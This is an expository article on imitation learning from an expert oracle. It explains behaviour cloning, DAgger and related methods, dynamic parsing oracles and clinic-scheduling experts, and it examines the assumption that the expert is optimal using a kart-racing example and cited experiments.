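# Imitation learning from an expert oracle, and the assumption that the expert is optimal and can solve the whole task

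## What it means to learn from an expert that is available during training

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a task by copying an expert that can already do it. The expert may be a person, a planning program, an optimisation solver or a larger model. In one large class of methods, the expert is available throughout training, so the learner can try the task, make mistakes, and find out what the expert would do in the situation it has reached. These methods usually assume that the expert is optimal and can solve the entire task.

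People use imitation learning mostly because the main alternative, reinforcement learning, is hard to set up and slow to train. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to a numerical reward. Somebody has to specify that reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that people can often demonstrate a task that they could not program. The rewards that are easy to write tend to be sparse. For example, a learner might get one point for finishing a lap of a race track, but if it steers at random it will practically never finish one, so it gets no information about what to change. Reinforcement learning can also need millions of interactions before it performs acceptably (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Going Beyond Expert Performance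 via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*), and limits of time and resources often rule it out on physical machines (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022, *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*).

Another reason to imitate an existing expert is speed, if the expert is good but slow. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) deals with problems such as assigning incoming patients to physicians, where a solver may need seconds or minutes for each decision and a trained model needs milliseconds.

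### The vocabulary, on one lap of a race track

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) taught a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A human player was the expert, and the program chose a steering position five times a second from the picture on the screen.

The state is the situation at one moment, here the kart's position, direction and speed. The action is what the driver does in that state, here a position of the steering control. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The horizon $T$ is the number of decisions in one attempt at the task. At five decisions per second, a sixty-second lap has $T = 300$. The kart program never receives the state itself. It receives an observation, the picture, and must choose an action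 using only what the picture shows.

Every decision has an immediate cost $C(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the state $s$ and the action $a$. Suppose that the cost is 1 whenever the kart is off the track and 0 otherwise. The task cost of a policy is its expected total over one attempt:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\left[C_\pi(s)\right]$$

Here $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected immediate cost of following $\pi$ in state $s$, and $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has been driving since the start. A driver who is off the track for an average of 12 of the 300 decisions has $J = 12$. The distribution depends on $\pi$ because a policy's earlier actions affect which states it reaches, so a poor driver faces states that a good driver rarely sees.

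The cost-to-go, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected remaining cost of taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Suppose the kart reaches a hairpin with 100 decisions left. If it turns in and the expert drives from then on, the remaining cost is 0. If it goes straight on for one decision before the expert takes over, it runs onto the grass and the expert needs six decisions to bring it back, so the cost-to-go is 6. If a beginner took over instead, the cost-to-go might be 40. If there were a ditch beside the hairpin that no driver could get out of, the cost-to-go of going straight on would be nearly 100 for either driver.

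Much of the literature counts rewards instead of costs, so that higher is better. Nothing else changes.

### The expert as an oracle

An expert oracle is an expert that the learner can query about any state during training, but not once the learner is in use. A human expert may no longer be available. A program may be too slow to run live, the case that *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (2017) considers, or it may depend on sensors and computing power that the finished system will not carry, as *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies* (2018) describes for self-driving cars. Despite the name, an oracle need not be infallible. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines the oracle as a function that takes a state and an action and returns the $Q$ value of some expert policy, which need not be optimal.

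A fixed set of recordings gives a learner less than an expert that is available during training, even when the same expert made them, because they hold only the states that the expert visited and the actions it took there. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on a grid. The recordings contain two shortest routes to a goal, and a learner that starts on the one square outside both routes has no information about which way to go. Similarly, recordings of a good kart driver contain hardly any pictures of the track from the grass. After a small error, the learner meets a picture unlike anything in its training data and makes a larger error.

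When an expert is available during training, the learner can ask it what to do in a particular state. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) builds its method on such queries instead of whole recorded runs. DAgger collects the expert's answers in states that the learner itself reaches, while behaviour cloning trains on recordings alone. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a kart-driving task in which DAgger led to fewer failed laps than behaviour cloning. In a patient-assignment problem, however, Gawas and colleagues found that interaction helped mainly when the expert had chosen its actions with full knowledge of future events. For experts without that foresight, a single batch of demonstrations already worked well.

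*UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023) trains a small language model to explain unlikely events, with a stronger language model as the expert. The small model writes an explanation. The method keeps the first few words, has the expert continue from them, and adds the combined text to the training set. When the expert costs too much to run during training, the paper instead uses a static set of the expert's own explanations.

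An oracle has to do more than a demonstrator. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) remarks that the interactive setting assumes "a much stronger access to expert". In a kart racing game, for example, a player who records ten laps only has to drive those laps well, while a player who serves as an oracle also has to know what to do when the kart is facing backwards.

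How much more depends on the request, and there are three main kinds:

- An action. The learner presents a state and the expert replies with what it would do there. It does not have to show that the action works out.
- The cost of an action. The expert supplies $Q$ for an action, which tells the learner how much a mistake matters as well as that it is one. Such answers are dear. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2019), on robot path planning, found that computing them meant running the oracle to the end of the task each time. This slowed training so much that the method settled for actions.
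- A takeover of control. The expert drives for a while from wherever the learner has got to. In *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* the takeover lasts one step, and the learner sees only what happens next, never the action itself. In robotics a person may hold the controls until the machine is safe again. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes robots that request such help from people who step in on their own judgement, and notes that each arrangement trades coverage, safety and the expert's effort against one another.

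An expert that can score every action can also identify the best one, because the learner can ask for each action's score and compare them. But an expert that can identify the best action cannot necessarily score the others. Human teachers may also give less precise help. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes corrections, where the teacher tells the robot how to improve, from evaluations, where the teacher tells it only how well it did.

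### Four claims in one assumption

"The expert is optimal and can solve the entire task" sounds like one assumption, or at most two. In practice it bundles four:

1. The expert's actions are the best possible, at least in the states it reaches when it does the task itself.
2. The expert can complete every part of the task.
3. The expert still acts well in the states that the learner's errors lead to.
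4. The learner can reproduce what the expert does.

A strict definition of optimality would imply some of these claims. Gavenski and colleagues call a policy optimal only if no other policy does better from any state, including states a clumsy learner might reach by mistake. But people normally judge an expert by its own runs. A driver can be considered an expert on the basis of laps that stayed on the tarmac, and those laps don't show how well the driver handles grass. One claim can therefore fail while the others hold, as the kart example shows.

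Suppose a careful driver keeps to the middle of the road, finishes every lap, recovers smoothly from any mishap, and steers in a way that a small network can learn from images. If the cost is lap time and a racing line would be four seconds faster, only the assumption that the expert takes the best possible actions fails, and a perfect copy of this driver will also be four seconds slow. If the cost is time spent off the track, the same driver is optimal, so the claim of optimality has no meaning until the cost is specified. The same failure occurs in path planning, where *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* trains on an approximation to its ideal oracle and accepts that the learner's policy class may contain policies that outperform the approximation.

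Now suppose the expert is a planning program whose map of the circuit leaves out a tunnel. The program can compute the best steering everywhere on the map, including the grass verges, and the learner can copy it. The program can't compute steering inside the tunnel, so the learner drives well only up to the entrance. In this case, the assumption that the expert can complete every part of the task is false.

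An autopilot set up for dry tarmac might drive a kart through a faultless lap, with steering simple enough to copy, but spin the kart when trying to correct a slide on wet grass. Its own laps would never reveal this weakness. A learner that slides onto the grass will therefore collect bad answers from the autopilot where it most needs good ones. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) points out that robot training methods that learn only from a person's corrections assume the person can always correct bad behaviour, which may be untrue when the person is not an expert user. Ross and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they argue that a mistake does little harm if the expert can return to normal driving within a few steps.

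Last, suppose that the expert reads the position of every kart from the game's memory. It knows when a rival has stalled beyond a blind bend, and it swerves left or right in time to avoid it. It drives optimally on every part of the track and after any mishap. The learner sees only the picture, which looks the same whichever side the rival is on. If it averages the expert's answers, it steers between left and right and hits the rival. Information that the expert has during training but the learner lacks in use is called privileged information. A learner can also fall short because its network is too simple to represent the expert's policy. Realizability is the condition that some policy the learner can represent matches the expert's. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* shows that without realizability, even an optimal oracle may not reduce the amount of data needed in the worst case.

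### How the literature words the assumption

Definitions of learning from an expert often include the assumption that the expert is optimal. Gawas and colleagues write that an expert guides the learner by showing actions, "typically assuming access to an optimal or near-optimal strategy". They also describe how researchers make this assumption without stating it. When researchers cannot solve a hard scheduling problem exactly, they solve a simplified version or stop the solver early, and in many cases treat the results as optimal demonstrations.

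In *Going Beyond Expert Performance*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write more bluntly that most current work "implicitly assumes that experts are optimal", or nearly so, and that this rarely holds in practice. This is their judgement rather than a count of papers, and it comes from a paper that introduces a method for imperfect experts. Their survey from the same year, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describes the expert more mildly as one or more "proficient" agents, which the learner is not generally meant to outperform.

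Gavenski and colleagues object to the word "expert" because it implicitly presumes optimality, which they call problematic. They prefer "teacher" unless somebody has established that the policy is optimal. To establish this, they require finitely many states and actions, full observability, and samples that cover every state. The kart meets almost none of these conditions, and neither would a car or robot arm. They ask researchers to publish more data about how their teachers behave, and can name only two works that do. The roboticists Celemin and Kober, in *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, want methods that avoid "assumptions of perfect teachers (oracles)", using "oracles" as a synonym for "perfect teachers".

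The assumption that the expert is optimal can also enter through the mathematics. Ross and colleagues write $\pi^*$ for the expert, although the symbol normally means the policy that earns the most reward, as it does in Celemin and colleagues. When only the teacher knows the true cost, Celemin and colleagues have the learner minimise a substitute computed from the teacher's feedback. They explicitly assume that this will also minimise the true cost, at least approximately.

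Nearly all of this wording concerns whether the expert's actions are the best possible. Fewer statements address what the learner can reproduce. An early one comes from Price and Boutilier, whose 2003 framework Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis build on. They assumed, among other things, that the learner can fully observe the expert's state, has the same actions available, and shares the expert's goals.

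## Choosing an expert and testing it before training

Almost anything that can produce an action for a given state can serve as an expert. Candidates differ in how good their actions are, which states they can handle, and how many resources they need to produce each action.

| Expert | How close to optimal | Where it can answer | Cost of a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search or planning program with a simulator | Improves with the amount of search | Any state the simulator can load | Grows with the amount of search |
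| Shortest-path algorithm | Optimal on its map, if the map is right | Anywhere on the map | Usually small |
| Exact solver | Optimal for the model it solves, or within a stated margin | Any state the model can describe | Up to minutes on hard problems |
| Oracle computed from labelled data | Exact on the correct path; elsewhere it depends on the design | Labelled examples only | Usually small, once somebody has labelled the data |
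| Human operator | Unknown, and variable | Any situation the person understands | High, in time and attention |
| Policy trained with privileged information | Unknown without tests | Any state, but reliably only near those it met in training | One pass through a network |
| Larger model | Unknown without tests | Any input, with the same reservation | One or more passes through a large network |

A search program needs a simulator that it can reset to the learner's state. It tries the available actions, plays each one forward and returns the action with the best result. How good that action is depends on how far the program looks ahead. Gawas and colleagues describe one expert that guides solvers for integer programs, which work by splitting a problem into smaller ones. The expert tries every variable on which the solver could split, solves a relaxed version of each resulting problem, and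 picks the variable that brings the most immediate improvement, though a different split might solve the whole problem sooner.

Shortest-path algorithms such as A* can guarantee the shortest route only on the map they are given. In *IndustryNav*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built 24 simulated warehouses and used A* as the expert for a DAgger learner. The planner divided an overhead picture of the floor into 0.6-metre cells and searched for a route through the free ones. It could replan when the agent left the route, so it could also guide a learner that strayed. Run on its own, the expert reached every goal, but some of its forward steps were apparent collisions, which a learner could copy. A step counted as one if something cut the movement short by more than 5%. These made up an average of 5.55% of forward steps in a run when forklifts and workers were moving about, and 3.0% when nothing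 else was moving.

Nobody can prove that a person's choices are optimal. People do use knowledge that no model contains, and Gawas and colleagues cite work on parcel delivery that imitates drivers for this reason. They also warn that people are inconsistent and subject to cognitive bias, and that large, reliable sets of human decisions are hard to collect. They consider human experts generally unsuitable for combinatorial problems. Gavenski and colleagues note that nobody has access to a human teacher's internal state, so a learner must learn from examples of what the teacher does.

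An expert can also be a trained network. In robotics, engineers may first train a policy in a simulator that gives it exact positions and forces, and then train a second policy to copy the first one's actions from camera images. The first policy quickly returns an action for any input, including inputs unlike its training data. A larger language model used as a teacher will likewise continue any text, though its guidance can get worse on text that a weaker model began.

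### Oracles computed from the correct answer

Labelled data includes the correct final result, and a program can work out the steps that produce it. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) describes this as trivial when the loss is the sum of a separate loss for each decision. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. If it mislabels the second word, the right label for the third is still the one in the data. In general, though, the paper says that finding the best action off the correct path "can be tricky", and it cites work on parsing.

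A dependency parser analyses a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In "He wrote her a letter.", the word "wrote" is the head of "He", "her", "letter" and the full stop, and "letter" is the head of "a". One common kind of parser, called arc-eager, builds these links in a single pass from left to right. It keeps a stack of words in progress and a queue of words still to come, and at each step it chooses one of four actions:

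- Shift moves the next word from the queue onto the stack.
- Left-arc makes the next word in the queue the head of the top word on the stack, and removes that top word.
- Right-arc makes the top word on the stack the head of the next word, and moves the next word onto the stack.
- Reduce removes the top word from the stack, and is legal only if that word already has a head.

The expert has the correct tree, which a human annotator drew. The learner has to choose its actions without it.

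The standard expert used to be a static oracle, a set of rules that turns the correct tree into one fixed sequence of actions. Goldberg and Nivre (2012), in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, showed that these rules are reliable only along that sequence, though they seem to apply in any situation. Suppose the parser has handled "He wrote" correctly but then shifts "her" onto the stack instead of using right-arc to link it to "wrote". The parser can only link a word on the stack to the next word in the queue, so "wrote" can no longer become the head of "her".

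The static oracle's next answers lose two more correct links. The word "her" has no head, so the parser can't remove it with reduce, and it stays above "wrote" on the stack. The oracle links "a" to "letter" and then keeps shifting, so the finished analysis lacks the links from "wrote" to "her", to "letter" and to the full stop. Making "letter" the head of "her" would have been better. That link is wrong, but it rules out no further correct links, because the parser can no longer give "her" its correct head. It also lets the parser remove "her" from the stack and link "wrote" to "letter" and the full stop, so the final analysis lacks only one correct link.

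Goldberg and Nivre's dynamic oracle finds such continuations. Let $c$ be the parser's current configuration (its stack, its queue and the links so far), $t$ an action, $t(c)$ the configuration that follows, and $T$ the correct tree. Let $L(A,T)$ be the number of links in $T$ that an analysis $A$ lacks. The cost of the action is

$$C(t;c,T) = \min_{A \text{ reachable from } t(c)} L(A,T) \; - \min_{A \text{ reachable from } c} L(A,T)$$

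The oracle accepts every action with a cost of zero, and there is always at least one. In the example, shifting "her" has a cost of 1, and making "letter" the head of "her" afterwards has a cost of 0. $C$ is the difference between an action's cost-to-go and that of the best available action, assuming the parser makes no further mistakes. This expert can therefore score actions as well as identify the best ones.

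Goldberg and Nivre defined the different oracles more exactly in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles* (2013). A static oracle maps a tree to one sequence of actions and is undefined outside that sequence. A non-deterministic oracle returns a set of actions, because several sequences may build the same tree, but it only has to be right while the correct tree is still reachable. A dynamic oracle also returns a set, and it must be right in every configuration the parser can reach.

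For the arc-eager parser, the cost of an action is the number of correct links that it makes impossible. Counting them works because if the parser can still make each of several correct links individually, it can make all of them together. The popular arc-standard parser, which links the top two words on the stack, lacks this property. With the words *a*, *b* and *c* on its stack, it can still make *c* the head of *b* or *b* the head of *a*, but not both, because each link requires removing a word that the other one needs.

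Goldberg and Nivre left the arc-standard case open. *A Tabular Method for Dynamic Oracles in Transition-Based Parsing* (Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta, 2014) solved it. The method evaluates a configuration by filling in a table of the smallest losses achievable for increasingly large portions of the stack and queue. The computation can grow with the cube of the sentence length, whereas a static oracle checks a few rules. Good answers off the correct path therefore exist for arc-standard parsing, but they take much more computation than answers on it.

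The dynamic oracle improved training. In the 2012 experiments, the parser followed its own choices 90% of the time from the third round onwards, whether or not they were right, and learned from the oracle's answers in the configurations it reached. Across ten languages, the share of words with the correct head and label averaged 1.5 percentage points higher than with static training. For English it rose from 84.9% to 87.6%, while Hungarian and Turkish hardly changed. Goldberg and Nivre also tried letting the parser choose among correct actions without leaving the correct path. The results for the ten languages were mixed, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the oracle's answers off that path. In *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser* (2016), Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues found that dynamic oracles also helped a neural parser.

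Goldberg and Nivre described their 2012 oracle as provably correct, but published a small correction a year later. For two of the four actions, the original formula had included a penalty for losing some links that an earlier mistake had already made impossible.

### Experts that plan for an uncertain future

An exact solver is exact only about the model it solves. When a decision depends on events that have not happened yet, somebody has to choose what the model will assume about them. In their review of combinatorial optimisation, Gawas and colleagues sort experts by that choice:

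- A myopic expert considers only the immediate cost.
- A deterministic expert plans for a single estimated future.
- A full-information expert plans for the future that actually occurs, which it can do in training because the simulator or the historical record contains it.
- A two-stage stochastic expert samples several possible futures, called scenarios, and picks the action with the best average result. It assumes that everything becomes known straight after that action.
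- A multi-stage stochastic expert allows for information arriving bit by bit, as it does in reality. Solving this model exactly is usually too expensive.

Gawas and colleagues found that most work on sequential decisions imitates myopic or full-information experts. Their case study compares the alternatives in a simulated clinic with four physicians. About 100 patients call during a session. Roughly a quarter are urgent, and these tend to call late. For each call, a receptionist must turn the patient away or assign a physician. The penalty is 200 for refusing an urgent patient and 50 for refusing any other patient. Assigning a physician other than the one the patient prefers carries a tenth of the penalty for refusing that patient. Each version of the learner was a small neural network trained on 4,000 simulated sessions.

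| Expert | Average cost of the expert alone | Copy trained on one batch | Copy trained interactively | Hours of interactive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information | 1,299 | 2,137 | 1,957 | 13.5 |
| Deterministic | not reported | 1,962 | 1,943 | 18.3 |
| Two-stage, 5 scenarios | not reported | 1,758 | 1,748 | 17.0 |
| Two-stage, 15 scenarios | not reported | 1,695 | 1,694 | 25.8 |
| Two-stage, 30 scenarios | 1,647 | 1,679 | 1,674 | 45.2 |

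The full-information expert did best by a wide margin when it ran alone, but its copies did worst. It accepts or refuses patients based on who will call later, which the learner can't know, so a large imitation gap was to be expected. Interactive training reduced the copy's cost by 8.5%, but it was still about 50% higher than the expert's. The copy of the 30-scenario expert came within 2% of that expert's cost. It is also much faster than the expert, which took about 31 hours on the test sessions.

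Whether more scenarios helped depended on the training time. The copy of the 5-scenario expert was ahead in the first three hours of interactive training, and the copy of the 15-scenario expert led for the next three. An expert that uses fewer scenarios can label more states in the same time, and early in training that seems to help more than better labels.

The clinic problem may favour the two-stage experts because its urgent patients call late, which makes it useful to keep places free. Gawas and colleagues acknowledge that these experts might have less of an advantage when arrivals are more evenly spread. They also leave open whether the result holds for larger problems such as vehicle routing.

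Gawas and colleagues then tested how much it matters if the solver stops before it has proved its solution optimal. A solver that stops early can report a gap, the most its solution could fall short of the optimum. With the 30-scenario expert, a permitted gap of 1% gave the learner a cost of 1,671 after 99 hours of training, 2% gave 1,674 after 45 hours, 5% gave 1,687 after 30 hours, and 10% gave 1,716 after 26 hours. Going from 1% to 10% raised the cost by less than 3% and cut training time by about three quarters. The gap is an upper limit, so the solutions may have been much closer to optimal than 10%. They recommend a gap of 2% for this problem. Using a near-optimal expert did little harm here, much less than using one that solved its problem optimally but with the wrong information.

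### Five checks before training

Anyone choosing an expert for the clinic by the experts' own results would have picked the full-information one. Each check below can expose a fault that the earlier ones miss.

1. Run the expert alone from the start of the task, in exactly the form that will answer the learner. Li and colleagues scored a planner that could steer while moving forward. When the same planner labelled training data, it could only go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The perfect score therefore belongs to a more capable controller than the one the learner copied. It also helps to record costs such as collisions separately from success.

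2. Compare the result with a known optimum or a bound. On small instances, an exhaustive search may find the optimum. On larger ones a bound has to do. In the clinic, no policy can have a lower average cost than 1,299, the result with perfect foresight. The 30-scenario expert's 1,647 is 27% above that. No receptionist has perfect foresight, so the comparison can't settle how much of the 27% a better policy could recover.

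3. Hand the expert control in states that a rough learner reached. This means training a learner briefly, letting it run, saving states from different points in its attempts, and having the expert finish from each one. A static parsing oracle would pass the first two checks perfectly, since from the start of a sentence it reproduces any tree that the parser can build. It would fail here, after a single wrong shift. Where possible, the expert's result should be set against the best result still achievable from the same state. In the parsing example, one of the three missing links was lost before the oracle took over.

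4. Ask the expert the same question twice. A solver that samples possible futures may answer differently each time, and so may a person. This does no harm if the answers are equally good, like the alternative action sequences in parsing. Otherwise it adds noise to the training data. Gawas and colleagues describe collecting several answers for each state and taking the majority or the average. Averaging carries the same risk as it did for the kart behind the stalled rival.

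5. Check whether the expert's actions can be predicted from what the learner will see. One way is to train two models on the same answers, one with the learner's observations and the other with everything the expert uses, and test both on new states. If only the second predicts well, the expert is relying on privileged information. If both do badly, the cause may be too little data, too small a network or an inconsistent expert. A quick trial copy is another option. In the clinic, half an hour of training on a single batch was enough to produce the full-information copy with its cost of 2,137.

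### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An autopilot will be the expert for the kart learner, and an attempt succeeds if the kart finishes the lap within 300 decisions. Starting from the grid, the autopilot succeeds in 190 of 200 runs, or 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 percentage points either way. In the next test, a roughly trained learner drives first and the autopilot then takes over. The autopilot succeeds in 90 of 100 takeovers after 50 decisions, and in 40 of another 100 after 250 decisions.

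The 95% success rate shows that the autopilot can usually complete the whole task from an ordinary start. It doesn't measure how well the autopilot drives, because a lap that takes 299 decisions counts the same as one that takes 200. It also doesn't show why ten runs failed. If all ten ended at the same bend, the autopilot can't do that part of the task, and a learner will get bad answers there every time. Failures scattered around the track would be less worrying.

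The early takeovers succeed 90% of the time, give or take 6 points. With samples of this size, the difference from 95% could easily be due to chance. The autopilot can evidently recover from most of the mistakes this learner makes in its first ten seconds, though another learner might make different ones.

The drop to 40%, give or take 10 points, is far too large to be chance, but it has at least two possible explanations. The autopilot may drive badly from the states the learner reaches, or the laps may already have been lost by then. A kart facing backwards half a lap from the finish with ten seconds left can't finish in time, whoever is driving. Telling these explanations apart requires running a stronger driver, such as a slow search program or a skilled player, from the same 100 states. If the stronger driver finishes 85 of the laps, the autopilot's driving is the problem. If it finishes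 42, the autopilot is doing about as well as anyone could, and its answers may still be worth copying.

Even then, 40% is the success rate for whole recoveries, so it doesn't mean that 60% of the autopilot's individual actions are wrong. A driver can choose the right action at the moment of takeover and spin five seconds later, and DAgger uses only the expert's action in each state that the learner reaches. The figure also doesn't show how often a better learner would get into such states. A learner that has trained for a few rounds will make different mistakes from the rough one, so the takeover test needs repeating with states from the newer learner's attempts.

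## Training the learner on the expert's answers

An expert may have good answers for the states a learner reaches, but they help only if the training procedure collects them. Behaviour cloning, the simplest procedure, does not collect them. Later methods collect the expert's answers in states that the learner helped to reach, and they differ mainly in how they turn those answers into a policy.

### Behaviour cloning

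Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning on recordings of the expert. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* explains, the loss $\ell$ depends on the kind of action. For a steering angle, it is the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's. For a choice among buttons or words, it is the negative log of the probability the learner assigns to the expert's choice.

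Ross and colleagues contrast what cloning minimises, on the left, with what a designer wants to minimise, on the right:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{clone}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \qquad\qquad \hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

The two problems differ only in whether they use the states the expert visits during an attempt, distributed as $d_{\pi^*}$, or those the learner visits, distributed as $d_\pi$. The problem on the right is harder because $d_\pi$ changes whenever the learner does, and the only way to find the new distribution is to run the learner.

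Researchers usually trace cloning to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version without a human driver. A program drew 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. The program had each road's position, so it could compute the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already planned to train the network on a person's driving, and warned that it would then need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake as well as of accurate driving.

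Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a follow-up version of ALVINN that learned from about five minutes of human driving. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded the road from anywhere else. To make up for this, the software made 14 extra copies of each picture, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van had strayed. It used a simple formula to adjust the driver's steering for each copy. The software also kept a varied store of 200 examples, because a long straight stretch would otherwise make the network worse at bends. With these changes, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

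The formula effectively acted as the expert whenever the van was off centre. This works well if someone can compute both what the learner would see after a mistake and how it should respond. Lane keeping allows that for small displacements, but many tasks don't. The extra pictures also didn't fill other gaps in the data. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer by the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when it drove the other way.

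### Forward training, SEARN and SMILe

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proposed two methods that query the expert in states the learner produces. One, forward training, trains a separate policy for each decision in the task. The first policy learns from the expert's answers at the start of the task. This policy is then run repeatedly, the expert labels the resulting states, and a second policy learns the next decision from those labels. The process repeats until the end of the task. Each policy learns from the states it will encounter in use, because the earlier policies are already fixed.

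Forward training needs a separate policy for each decision, so a kart lap of 300 decisions needs 300 policies. They must be trained in order, and the learner can't drive a whole lap until the last one is ready. Forward training also can't handle a task with no fixed length.

SEARN, which is slightly older, uses one policy that moves gradually away from the expert. Daumé, Langford and Marcu introduced it in *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) for outputs made of linked parts, such as the letters of a word or the labels in a sentence. It starts with the expert's policy. In each round, it runs the current policy on the training examples and, at each decision, estimates the loss that each possible choice would lead to if the current policy made the remaining decisions. A classifier learns to pick the choices with low estimated loss. The next policy follows this classifier with a small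 probability $\alpha$ and the old policy the rest of the time, so the expert's share shrinks with every round.

SEARN's guarantee requires very small steps. According to *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), the theory sets the step size $\alpha$ at $1/T^3$, where $T$ is the number of parts in the output, and allows up to $2T^3 \ln T$ rounds. For an output with 20 parts, the limit is about 48,000 rounds. In experiments people take much larger steps, which the guarantee does not cover.

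SMILe, the other method from Ross and Bagnell, is similar but needs only the expert's action in each state, without any costs. It starts with $\pi_0$, which always does what the expert would do. In round $n$, a new policy $\hat\pi_n$ learns to copy the expert in the states that the previous mixture reaches, and then takes over a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's remaining share. After $n$ rounds the mixture is

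$$\pi_n = (1-\alpha)^n\,\pi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha(1-\alpha)^{i-1}\,\hat{\pi}_i$$

After $n$ rounds, the expert therefore still makes a fraction $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the decisions. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 12% after 20 rounds. Training can stop at any point if the expert is removed and the other shares are scaled up to sum to 1.

The finished SMILe policy picks one of its component policies at random for each decision, and earlier policies are more likely to be chosen. In the 20-round example, the first-round policy makes about 11% of the decisions and the last-round policy about 1.5%. The first-round policy, which is used most often, is a plain behaviour clone because it learned only from states that the expert reached.

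### The DAgger loop

DAgger produces a single policy instead of a mixture, and it keeps every answer the expert has given. Ross and colleagues write the loop as follows, where $\hat\pi_i$ is the learner in round $i$:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any learner $\hat\pi_1$.
2. Choose who acts in this round: $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$.
3. Let $\pi_i$ attempt the task one or more times, and record every state it visits.
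4. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states. The pairs $(s, \pi^*(s))$ make up this round's data, $\mathcal{D}_i$.
5. Add $\mathcal{D}_i$ to $\mathcal{D}$.
6. Train the next learner, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $\mathcal{D}$.
7. Repeat from line 2 for $N$ rounds, then return the learner that does best in validation.

The weight $\beta_i$ in line 2 is the probability that the expert, rather than the learner, acts at each decision. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* explains that the formula stands for this random switch, not an average of the two actions. Normally $\beta_1 = 1$, so the expert performs the first round alone and the first trained learner is a behaviour clone. The simplest schedule then sets $\beta$ to 0 in all later rounds. Another multiplies $\beta$ by a constant $p$ after every round. With $p = 0.5$, the expert makes half of the decisions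 in round two and a quarter in round three.

Line 4 records the expert's action no matter who acted. Suppose that in round two the learner takes a bend too wide and ends up on the grass. The learner's steering determines which pictures enter the dataset, but each picture is paired with the steering the expert would have chosen. The learner in round three has therefore trained on pictures from the grass. It may fail somewhere else, which provides the next set of examples. The old data stay in the dataset so that training on the grass doesn't make the learner worse on the road.

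### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with the earlier methods on two video games and a handwriting task, and ran the iterative methods for 20 rounds on each.

The kart experiment used a Super Tux Kart track that floats in space, so a kart that leaves the track falls, and the game puts it back in the centre. The kart moved at a fixed speed. The learner was a simple linear formula that computed the steering from the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 data points, with answers from a human expert. For DAgger, the expert drove only in the first round.

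Cloning didn't improve as the expert recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and later ones added little about recovering from mistakes. SMILe improved, but after 20 rounds it still fell off about twice a lap, partly because its random choice among policies sometimes picked a bad action. DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Those 15 laps took about 50 minutes of driving at five decisions per second. The same linear formula could drive the track without falling, so the cloned driver failed because of its data, not because the learner was too simple.

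In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate exactly what each action would do. The learner received only features of the picture and of its own recent actions, and chose which of four buttons to press five times a second. Each round added 5,000 data points. The score was how far Mario got in randomly generated stages before dying, finishing or reaching the 60-second time limit. The average stage was about 4,250 units long.

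The Mario learner trained only on the planner's recordings often got stuck at obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of standing right next to one. A learner that jumped slightly too late had no data for the state it ended up in. It pressed the wrong buttons, and because the picture then stayed the same, it kept pressing them. More recordings from the planner couldn't fix this. Under DAgger, the learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner labelled those states with the buttons it would press, and later learners jumped free.

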